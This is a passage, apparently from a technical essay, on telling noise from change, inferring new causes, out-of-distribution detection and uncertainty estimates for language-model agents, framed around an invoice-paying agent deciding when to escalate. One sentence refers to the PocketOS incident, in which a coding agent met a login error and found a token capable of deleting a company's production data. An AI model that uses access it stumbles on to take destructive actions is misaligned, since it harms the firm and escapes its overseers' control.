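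A real agent has to estimate *v* and *s* from the bills, which is hard because both make the bills vary more. Piray and Daw point out that *v* and *s* have opposite effects on autocorrelation, the tendency of each observation to resemble the one before. A noisy courier might charge $1,000, $1,200, $990 and $1,010, whereas a drifting one might charge $1,000, $1,200, $1,190 and $1,210. The first two bills are the same in both series, so only the later ones show which kind of courier it is.

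The obvious shortcut is to learn more from larger errors. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu, 2025) describes a simple version for outcomes between 0 and 1, in which the learning rate is the squared error divided by 4κ. An error of 1 replaces the old belief completely if κ is 0.25, but moves it by only a tenth if κ is 2.5. Ikwunne and colleagues note that κ should be higher in noisy settings, where large errors are uninformative, so the shortcut still requires an estimate of the noise.

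### Oddballs and change points

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested whether people interpret equally surprising events differently. Their 39 participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls fired from a cannon at its center. The cannon was visible during practice but hidden during the test, so participants had to infer its aim from where earlier balls had landed.

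In one condition, the cannon kept the same aim for a while and then swung to a random new direction (a change point). In the other, the aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a ball landed at a random spot unrelated to the aim (an oddball). Both events put a ball far from the shield. The player should move the shield toward the new spot after a change point, because the next ball will probably land near it, but should leave the shield roughly where it was after an oddball.

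The participants largely did this. Surprise increased learning when it signaled a change point and reduced learning when it signaled an oddball. Surprise had no reliable effect when averaged over the two conditions, so a researcher who ignored the context could have concluded that it doesn't affect learning.

Nassar and colleagues also recorded the participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The P300, a response that begins about 300 milliseconds after an event, was larger after both change points and oddballs. A larger P300 predicted more learning in the change-point condition and less in the oddball condition. They looked for a signal that directly distinguished the two events and found none, though scalp electrodes could easily miss one. They conclude that the P300 reflects surprise and that later processing determines its effect according to context. An artificial agent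 could likewise compute one surprise score and then separately infer what it means.

*Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (Foucault, Weber and Hunt, 2025) compared sudden changes with gradual drift. Two groups of 30 people tried to catch beams from a star with a paddle. The average direction of the beams jumped occasionally for one group and drifted a little each time for the other. Large errors sharply increased learning only in the group that faced jumps. A model that assumed jumps fitted better than one that assumed drift for all 30 people in the jump group, but for only three in the drift group.

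Participants also chose between a small paddle, which earned more, and a large one, which was safer when the beams were widely scattered. Foucault and colleagues used this choice to test whether people confused a shift in direction with an increase in scatter. In the group that faced jumps, people used the large paddle more often for about two observations after a shift in direction and for almost ten after an increase in scatter. They needed about three observations to register that the scatter had changed.

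### How well people tell noise from change

Foucault and colleagues had told their participants how the star behaved, and people do worse when nobody explains the rules. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) asked 70 people to choose repeatedly between two shapes, each of which brought a gain and a loss of up to £1. In some blocks the amounts varied widely around a fixed average, while in others the average moved every 9 to 15 turns. Both kinds of block covered a similar range of amounts, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the amounts.

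Participants learned faster when volatility was high, as they should. But they didn't consistently learn more slowly when noise was high, and when volatility was low, extra noise made them learn faster. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* also reports no general decrease in learning under high noise.

Pulcu and Browning reproduced this pattern with an ideal learner whose estimates of noise and volatility they had made coarser. The coarse model often mistook noise for volatility. They had tuned the coarseness to each participant's choices, so a good match with those choices is weak evidence for the model. Participants' pupil size, which the researchers used as a measure of belief updating, also followed the model's estimates, and this is better evidence.

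Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, obtained a more favorable result. In their experiment, 223 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. The bird's wandering was the source of volatility, and the wind, which blew the bags off course, was the source of stochasticity. On average, people learned faster when the bird wandered more, and slower when the wind was stronger. Still, almost 30% adjusted the wrong way to the wind, and 35% did so to the bird.

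Foucault and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain the difference. Piray and Daw told participants that the bird moved a little on every turn. Pulcu and Browning told theirs nothing about the task's structure, so those participants may have treated every large error as a possible sudden change.

*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) confirmed the average result with the bird task in a larger sample of 2,532 people. It used strict criteria to pick out clear cases and found 526 people who responded correctly to both sources of uncertainty, 349 who treated noise as change and 315 who treated change as noise. More than half the sample fitted none of these groups, so the counts don't establish how common each error is in general, but neither is rare. People who treated noise as change scored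 higher on anxiety and depression than those who treated change as noise.

Clear instructions could help an artificial agent too. If the finance director tells it that the cleaning contract has a fixed price and that the courier's prices follow the cost of fuel, it no longer has to work this out from months of bills.

### Inferring a hidden cause

So far, the agent has only had to decide whether a process it knows has changed. In latent cause inference, the agent also considers whether it may be facing a process it has never encountered. A latent cause is an unobserved situation that the agent infers to explain what it observes.

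*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a person who has learned that a light predicts an electric shock. One day the light comes on and no shock follows. The person could lower the old expectation, or could infer that this is a different, safe situation and start a separate record for it. A separate record can reduce fear quickly, but it leaves the old expectation intact, so the fear can return if the person later infers that the dangerous situation is back. The person can also divide the update between the two explanations. If the old situation has a probability of 0.8 and the new one 0.2, both records are updated in those proportions.

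A separate record would stop one strange bill from distorting the invoice agent's three years of data on ordinary bills. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Prior.** The agent needs a probability for each known cause and some probability in reserve for a new one. The usual choice is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where newcomers tend to join crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. After *n* events, a cause that produced *k* of them has a prior of *k*/(*n* + *c*), and a new cause has a prior of *c*/(*n* + *c*). The number *c*, called the concentration, controls how readily the agent expects new causes. With 9 past events under one cause and a concentration of 1, the old cause gets 0.9 and a new one gets 0.1.
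2. **Likelihood.** The agent then asks how probable the event would be under each cause. Say a bill this large has a likelihood of 0.01 under the old cause and 0.2 under a new one. Since the agent has no record of the new cause, the 0.2 has to come from its starting beliefs about what an unknown cause might produce.
3. **Posterior.** Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the old cause and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a new one. The probability of a new cause is 0.02/0.029, or about 0.69.

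If the old cause is noisier and gives such a bill a likelihood of 0.1, the products are 0.09 and 0.02, and the probability of a new cause is only about 0.18, because the same bill is now much easier to explain as noise. This probability is the weight *mS*/(1 + *mS*) from the previous section. In the first version, the Bayes factor surprise *S* is 0.2/0.01 = 20 and the prior odds *m* are 1 to 9.

The result also depends on the length of the record and on the concentration:

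| Past events | Concentration | Likelihood under old cause | Likelihood under new cause | Probability of a new cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

With 99 past events instead of 9, the probability of a new cause falls from 0.69 to 0.17, because the Chinese restaurant process makes new causes rarer as the record grows. This is sensible for typing errors, but a fraudster could exploit a supplier's long, clean record. A longer record can also raise the probability of a new cause by giving the agent a narrower idea of normal bills, which lowers the likelihood of this bill under the old cause.

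The same method can recognize when an old situation returns. Suppose eight of the nine past bills were ordinary and one was for cleanup after a flood, and a $19,000 bill has a likelihood of 0.3 if the cause is a flood. With the other values from the first row, the probabilities are about 0.52 for another flood, 0.34 for something new and 0.14 for an ordinary bill, so the agent can check whether there was another flood.

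### When the agent fails to notice a new situation

Latent cause models create a new cause when a known one predicts badly, so the known one has to predict something definite. Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024), in *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, studied this with short stories set in one of two cafes. Events unfolded differently in each cafe, but nobody told the participants this. Some participants read the stories in blocks of 40 from the same cafe, while others read stories that alternated between the two. In a final test with the cafes in random order, those who had read in blocks predicted the next event correctly 88% of the time and the others 59%. Guessing would give 50%. A repeat of the experiment gave 90% and 65%.

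A standard neural network showed the opposite pattern. Training in blocks made it overwrite what it had learned about one cafe with what it learned about the other. To explain the human results, Beukers and colleagues used a model that can start a new schema (a learned pattern of how events unfold). The model makes a large error at the boundary between blocks and starts a new schema there. When the cafes alternate, switching doesn't reliably produce large errors, so the model often puts both cafes into one muddled schema. The model also predicted that people who started with alternating stories would do worse even if blocks followed, and a further experiment confirmed this.

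An invoice agent could fail in the same way. If genuine and fraudulent bills from one supplier alternated from the start, the agent might learn a single, very noisy pattern in which neither kind is surprising.

An agent that keeps a completely separate model for each cause has to relearn whatever the causes have in common. In *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a network that shares most of its knowledge across causes and adds a distinct signal for each one. When it learned several mathematical functions in turn, it forgot only a little of the earlier ones and learned later ones faster. However, they made the cue to the current function so clear that the network would always identify it. The result therefore shows a good way to store knowledge about different situations, but the test didn't measure how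 reliably an agent would notice a new one.

### Possibilities missing from the model

The "new cause" in these calculations still produces bills, which the agent already has a category for, whereas the first court order fit no existing category. The agent can also estimate how often something outside its categories will turn up. Alan Turing devised a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next case is of an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of cases. Suppose the agent has sorted 1,000 documents, and 12 of them, including a customs notice and a tax refund, were the only ones of their type. The chance that the next document is of an unseen type is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

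This works because a document whose type appears only once in the pile would have been new to an agent that had seen the other 999. That is true of 12 of the 1,000 documents.

Good-Turing estimation and the Chinese restaurant process can give very different probabilities that the next case will be of a new type. After nine cases, the Chinese restaurant process with a concentration of 1 puts this probability at 10%, however many types have occurred. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of cases whose type has occurred exactly once, so it is 0% if all nine cases were of the same type and 100% if they were all of different types. Neither figure is believable after only nine cases, so the Good-Turing method needs a longer record, but it has the advantage of taking into account how varied the record is.

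Good-Turing estimation also assumes that future documents come from the same mix as past ones, which fails if the firm starts trading in another country. The result depends on how the agent sorts documents. If it counts each supplier's bills as a separate type, it will find many more types that occur only once. The 1.2% rate also doesn't show whether the next unfamiliar document will be a harmless brochure or a court order.

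When the agent learns of a possibility it had never considered, it has to fit it into its existing beliefs. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. The agent makes room for the new possibility by lowering the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the agent gives 60% to a billing mistake and 40% to a price rise, and the finance director then mentions email fraud, which the agent had never considered. If it gives fraud 25%, the billing mistake falls to 45% and the price rise to 30%, still a ratio of 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much probability fraud should get. In later work, Karni and Vierø also allow for people who know they may be missing something and give some weight to discoveries they can't yet describe.

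The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The suggestion should raise the probability he gives to their being simply good friends, relative to the probability he gives to an affair.

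Steele and Stefánsson's objection is convincing, and it makes an agent harder to design. If the ratios can change, then whenever the agent learns of a new explanation, it has to reconsider how likely the old ones are relative to each other, instead of just scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor.

### What one strange event can show

After a single $19,000 bill, the agent can calculate how badly the bill fits the old pattern, but it can't use autocorrelation to tell noise from a lasting change, because it has no later bill to compare. In Yu and Dayan's simulation, the algorithm waited ten trials after each detected change before settling on a new color. People needed three observations to register a change in the scatter of the beams. With a supplier that bills monthly, even three observations would take three months, and the firm might have paid $57,000 by then.

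Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, found that after a highly surprising event that signals a likely change, people discard what they knew and relearn in a single step. This works when large surprises usually mean change. In Nassar and colleagues' oddball condition, people who did this would have moved the shield to the wrong place after every oddball.

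With only one event, the agent's conclusion depends heavily on its initial assumptions. In the table above, the probability of a new cause for the same $19,000 bill ranges from 0.17 to 0.92. The agent can test this dependence by repeating the calculation with other plausible assumptions. If the answer changes from "probably noise" to "probably something new", the agent needs another kind of evidence, such as a signed order or an answer from the manager. That could settle the question within minutes, while waiting for more bills would take months.

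The agent should ask the manager why the bill is so high as well as whether to pay it. If the manager just replies "pay it", the agent still won't know whether to expect $2,000 or $19,000 next month.

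## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in neural networks and language models

The invoice agent can count past payments to the packaging supplier because the firm keeps a payment log. The neural network inside the agent has no such record of its training text. During training, each piece of text slightly changes the same set of numbers, the network's weights, but isn't stored in a form that anyone could search for a particular court order. Even a complete list of the training documents would be of limited use, since almost every new document differs from all earlier ones in some detail.

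Researchers therefore estimate novelty indirectly, from how a network responds to an input. They call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the network's training data. The common estimators need different kinds of access:

| Estimator | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A generative model of the inputs | How probable the input is under that model |
| Distance | The network's internal activations | How far the input lies from known examples |
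| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained networks | How much their predictions differ |
| Token probability | The probability of each token in an answer | How probable the answer was under the model |
| Stated confidence | One extra question to the model | The probability of being right that the model reports |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | How widely the answers differ in meaning |
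| Activation probe | Activations, plus answers marked right or wrong | How much a case resembles earlier errors |

The last four come from work on language models and mostly estimate whether an answer is wrong. This is not quite the same as estimating whether a question is new, because a model can get familiar questions wrong and new ones right.

### Why low likelihood is a poor test

A generative model learns how probable different images or documents are. The obvious test for novelty is to give the model an input and stop if it assigns that input a low likelihood.

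In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The scores were in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favor of the house numbers. A system that stopped at low likelihoods would therefore have been more likely to stop at the familiar kinds of photograph than at the house numbers.

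Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data is "simpler" than the training data. Images of house numbers are mostly smooth patches of color, so each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbors. Likewise, a language model could give a high likelihood to a page that no supplier would send, such as one word repeated 200 times.

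*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a corrected test, which flags an input if its likelihood is above or below the usual range for the training data. A very high likelihood can be a warning sign because the most probable outcome isn't always a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that result would be suspicious because a typical sequence has about 600 heads. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases, but it misses any unfamiliar input whose likelihood falls within the usual range.

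Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with exactly the right probabilities is not guaranteed to detect anomalies. For continuous quantities, likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit, so it depends on how the quantity is recorded. Suppose the firm's bills have a density of 0.002 per dollar around $100 and 0.0001 per dollar around $10,000. The larger bill looks 20 times as unusual. If the firm recorded the natural logarithm of each amount instead, each density would be multiplied by the amount, giving 0.2 and 1. The same $100 bill would then look five times as unusual as the $10,000 one.

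Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. It can also give them all the same density, in which case the typicality test passes everything. Likelihood's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on an assumption about representation that people rarely state. The result doesn't show that likelihood always fails in practice, because the representations in the proofs are contrived.

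Their preferred remedy is to divide the input's probability density under normal conditions by its density under a background model. A change of units affects both densities equally and cancels out. Bayes factor surprise is a ratio of this kind. The designer still has to guess what abnormal inputs look like in order to build the background model. Scoring a range of amounts instead of an exact amount also avoids the problem with units. The proofs don't carry over directly to text, which isn't continuous, though Le Lan and Dinh point out that dividing text into tokens (words or parts of words) involves similarly arbitrary choices.

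### Distance and disagreement

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, which can be treated as a point in space. A distance-based detector measures how far a new point lies from the points of known examples, using either the nearest one or the average of all of them. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, accounts for how much the known examples vary in each direction. Suppose they usually vary by 1 unit in one direction and by 10 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. For an input 5 units from the average in both directions, the first adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds only 0.25.

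This works only if the activations preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network trained to tell bills from other documents may ignore bank account numbers, and so miss a forged bill that differs from a real one only in its account number.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The training data pushes them toward the same answers on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones they are freer to differ. A standard measure of their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a bill is genuine:

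| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average prediction is 50% in both rows. In the first, the networks all predict close to 50% for the bill, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. In the second, their predictions differ because they have learned incompatible rules, which suggests epistemic uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger, a method for training robots with human help, uses ensemble disagreement to measure novelty. Ensembles of large models take a lot of compute, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

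### The noisy television

Designers of exploring agents have long had trouble distinguishing novelty from noise. An agent in a maze may go a long time without reaching a reward, so its designer can add a reward for surprise, which draws the agent toward places it can't yet predict. If the maze contains a television showing static, the agent may stay in front of it forever, because nothing it has seen helps it predict the next frame. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) traces this example to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2010.

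An agent that seeks information gain eventually moves on from a random process like the slot machine described earlier, because it learns less from each outcome. For a player who knows nothing about the machine's odds, the first pull brings 1 bit of surprise and, on average, about 0.28 bits of information about those odds. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the next pull still brings 1 bit of surprise, but the expected information has fallen to about 0.007 bits.

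Information gain is hard to calculate for a large network, so designers often use substitutes. In random network distillation, one network learns to imitate the outputs of a network with fixed, random weights. The imitation is usually worse on unfamiliar inputs, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* found that agents using this method did poorly in random environments. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) added a memory of past surprises and improved performance in a maze with a television by around 25%, although the television still produced the highest rewards. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes monitoring learning progress instead, so that the agent stops seeking out static once its predictions stop improving.

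The invoice agent could have the same trouble with reference numbers. If every bill carries 12 random digits, they contribute about 40 bits of surprise, four times as much as the $19,000 cleaning bill. An agent that escalated based on total surprise would ask about every bill. An agent that used information gain would correctly ignore the digits, but it could also miss a fraudulent bill from a long-standing supplier, because its beliefs change less as records accumulate.

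Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether randomness distracts people as well. They recruited 63 participants and analyzed the choices of 57. As in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, participants moved between images by clicking disks. They had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each person could find only one of them. Partway along the route, one disk led to a region of 50 images, where two of the three disks led to another random image and the third led back out.

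People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, but they kept returning to the random region, and their searches got no shorter over the next four rounds. Even some who had found the 4-franc goal, the best available, kept exploring that region. A model based on seeking novelty explained people's choices best, followed by one based on seeking information gain. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants could reconstruct the whole path toward the goal, so the exploration wasn't simply due to a failure to learn the layout.

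Participants could act, and each click brought up a distinct picture, which the researchers compare to changing channels or scrolling through social media. The result therefore doesn't show that people would sit and watch static. Exploring was also free, and a fee for each click might have shortened the searches.

### Estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong

A language model generates one token at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so a common correction is to take the geometric mean, which here is about 0.71. Neither figure distinguishes uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one amount may still split it between "$17,000" and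 "seventeen thousand dollars".

Stated confidence is easier to obtain. A program can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True". But whatever caused a wrong answer may also affect the model's assessment of it.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. A program runs the same question through the model several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose the invoice agent is asked ten times how many buildings the cleaning contract covers. If 50% of the answers give four buildings, 30% give five and 20% give seven, the semantic entropy is about 1.5 bits. If all ten answers give four buildings, it is zero.

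A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using answers that people or another model have marked right or wrong. It can pick up signals that don't appear in the text, but it needs marked examples and access to the activations, which companies that sell models often don't provide.

### When repeated answers share a mistake

Semantic entropy has a sound basis when a question has exactly one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that high entropy then guarantees a problem, because a model that spreads its probability over many answers can't give much to the right one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model is right. It makes a correct answer likely if the model is usually accurate, but the model may also be concentrating its probability on a wrong answer.

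Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these mistakes. They collected wrong answers to science and trivia questions and had the model answer each question 15 more times. If all 15 answers meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested how well each estimator separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score called AUROC. This is the probability that the estimator ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions:

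| Estimator | Errors that vary between answers | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe, with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

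Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best when the errors varied and the worst when they didn't. It can't distinguish a mistake that is repeated every time from a correct answer that is repeated every time, because both have the same entropy.

The four models date from 2024 and have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over to current models. But scale alone may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so their share of all errors grew.

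Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that most uncertainty methods for language models only cluster a model's own outputs, which measures consistency, not correctness. The table supports this criticism for semantic entropy, but the criticism applies less well to probes, which learn from checked answers.

A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model had made a self-consistent error. Evidence that doesn't come from a model is even better. If the invoice agent has read an outdated contract, it may answer "four buildings" every time, and a second model reading the same file would probably agree. Correcting them would require the current contract or someone at the cleaning company.

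### Questions with several right answers

The proof about high entropy fails when a question has more than one right answer. Suppose someone asks for one part of the "fire triangle", the three things a fire needs. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, so a model that gave each a third of its probability would have an entropy of 1.58 bits even though it lacked no relevant information.

Tomov and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a standard identity. Let *p*\* be the true distribution of answers and *p* the model's:

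Total uncertainty = entropy of *p*\* + divergence of *p* from *p*\*

The entropy is aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for Bayesian surprise) is epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the model divides its probability equally among three answers. If they are the three parts of the fire triangle, and these are equally common answers, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If they are three possible numbers of buildings, only one of which is right, its epistemic uncertainty is 1.58 bits. The model's probabilities are the same either way, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

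Ensembles have the same problem. If three networks each assigned all their probability to a different part of the fire triangle, their disagreement would be as high as possible, but their average prediction would be exactly right.

To test the estimators, Tomov and colleagues built MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, two sets of questions that each have several valid answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often the relevant facts appear together in text. The performance of existing methods fell to near chance on these questions. Much earlier work avoided the problem by testing only questions with one answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates whether a model knows enough to answer a question, explicitly treats ambiguity as negligible.

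Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes extra information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the variance of an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and trains a separate estimate of ambiguity. The variance tracked the model's errors, while the ambiguity estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The ambiguity estimate matched disagreement among people only when the dataset included labels recording it.

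If an invoice agent names three different couriers when asked repeatedly which one to use, it may not know the firm's choice, or the firm may have approved all three. The agent could find out from a list of approved couriers in the firm's rules, and then choose one without asking.

### Familiar words in a new situation

These estimators mostly compare a case with what a model learned in training. A language model trained on most public text has learned from many court orders, fraudulent emails and notices of changed bank details. The first court order to reach the invoice agent may therefore look ordinary by every measure based on its wording, but the agent has never handled one and has no information about who at the firm is allowed to act on it. A routine case can also look unfamiliar, as when a regular courier sends an ordinary bill in a language the firm has never dealt with.

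The agent therefore also needs to measure novelty against its own history at the firm, which, unlike the training data, it can still search. It could describe each case by the facts that matter to the decision, such as the supplier, document type, bank account and requested action, and count how often each has come up before. The court order would then have a count of zero for both its document type and the requested action, even if its language is ordinary.

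Choosing those facts is difficult. If the bank account isn't among them, the agent won't notice that it has changed. But if the agent counts every combination of facts, nearly every bill could count as new, since four facts with 50 possible values each make 6.25 million combinations. It makes more sense to count only the few combinations that matter, such as the supplier and bank account together.

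Some new situations can't be detected from the text an agent reads. If a payment database returns last month's records by mistake, they look just like the correct ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model cannot use introspection to estimate uncertainty that comes from its tools and surroundings. To catch the database error, the agent has to check the date on the records or compare them with another source. A similar problem may have contributed to the PocketOS incident. The agent encountered a login error, one of the most familiar messages for a coding agent, but the token it found could delete the company's production data.

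### Uncertainty over many steps

An agent's task can fail at any of dozens of steps, so a confidence score for one answer isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents need an uncertainty estimate for the whole sequence of actions and observations. It describes ways to combine the scores for individual steps, such as multiplying them or taking the lowest.

Calibrated confidence at each step doesn't determine an agent's chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it. At each step, the agent is 95% confident and is right 95% of the time, so its confidence is calibrated. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. If it gets every step wrong in 5% of attempts and makes no errors in the rest, it succeeds 95% of the time. If every attempt contains exactly one error, it never succeeds.

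Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well the usual estimators predict whether an agent's whole attempt succeeded. They used five models, most of them small, on airline, retail and telecom customer service tasks and on tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The average AUROC was 0.63 for methods that used token probabilities, 0.69 for asking the model to judge its own attempt, and 0.71 for running the task three more times and comparing which actions the agent took. These averages use the best method of each type for each model and task, chosen after the results were in, so a firm that had to pick one method in advance should expect a lower AUROC.

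How the scores from each step were combined could matter more than which score was used. For one model on the telecom tasks, the same token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. An AUROC of 0.23 means the agent was usually more confident in its first turn when it went on to fail than when it went on to succeed.

Repeating a task is also impractical when its actions have real effects. The invoice agent can't pay a bill three more times to check its consistency, so it would need a simulated payment system. It could instead reconsider only its next action several times, but when Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with one model on the airline tasks, the AUROC was no higher than 0.59.

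Lin and colleagues looked at confidence while a task was still under way. At every step, agents stated the probability that they would eventually succeed. Some answered trivia questions by searching for facts, with a limit of six steps, while others did simulated household chores with a limit of 50. The table shows the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

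| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, trivia | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, trivia | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | +30 | +83 |

All four were badly overconfident late in a task, though the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rests on only 13 late steps. On the chores, this was partly because successful attempts tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. Step count predicted the outcome of the chores much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the trivia questions, where most attempts were short, step count separated Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes from its failures no better than chance, and its stated confidence did better. An invoice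 agent that usually settles a bill in six steps and has now taken 30 has a reason to ask for help, even if it reports that everything is going well.

However, such a sign may come too late. In the chores, the first error came about a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' stated confidence in the action at that point averaged about 85%, so a rule that stopped them only when confidence was low would probably have missed many of these errors. The agents undid the damage about 60% of the time, but they had used up so many steps that they completed the task in no more than 10% of these attempts.

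## Setting the threshold from the cost of an error and the cost of asking

Whether 85% confidence is enough to act on depends on what a mistake would cost and what a question would cost. Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a bill, and *p* is the probability that paying is right. A question costs *c*, which covers the finance director's time and any delay. A wrong payment costs *w*, and a right one costs nothing. If the agent asks, the firm loses *c* for certain. If it pays, the firm loses *w* with probability 1 − *p*, or (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Asking is cheaper when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as:

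*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, if an error costs more than a question and the agent knows its true chance of being right, this threshold gives the lowest expected cost. Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| An error costs | Ask when the probability of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much as a question | 0.50 |
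| 4 times | 0.75 |
| 10 times | 0.90 |
| 50 times | 0.98 |

If a question costs $20, the threshold is 0.75 for an $80 overcharge on a courier's bill and 0.98 for a $1,000 loss. It rises to about 0.999 if the firm could lose the whole $19,000 on the cleaning bill. A single confidence cutoff for every bill would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

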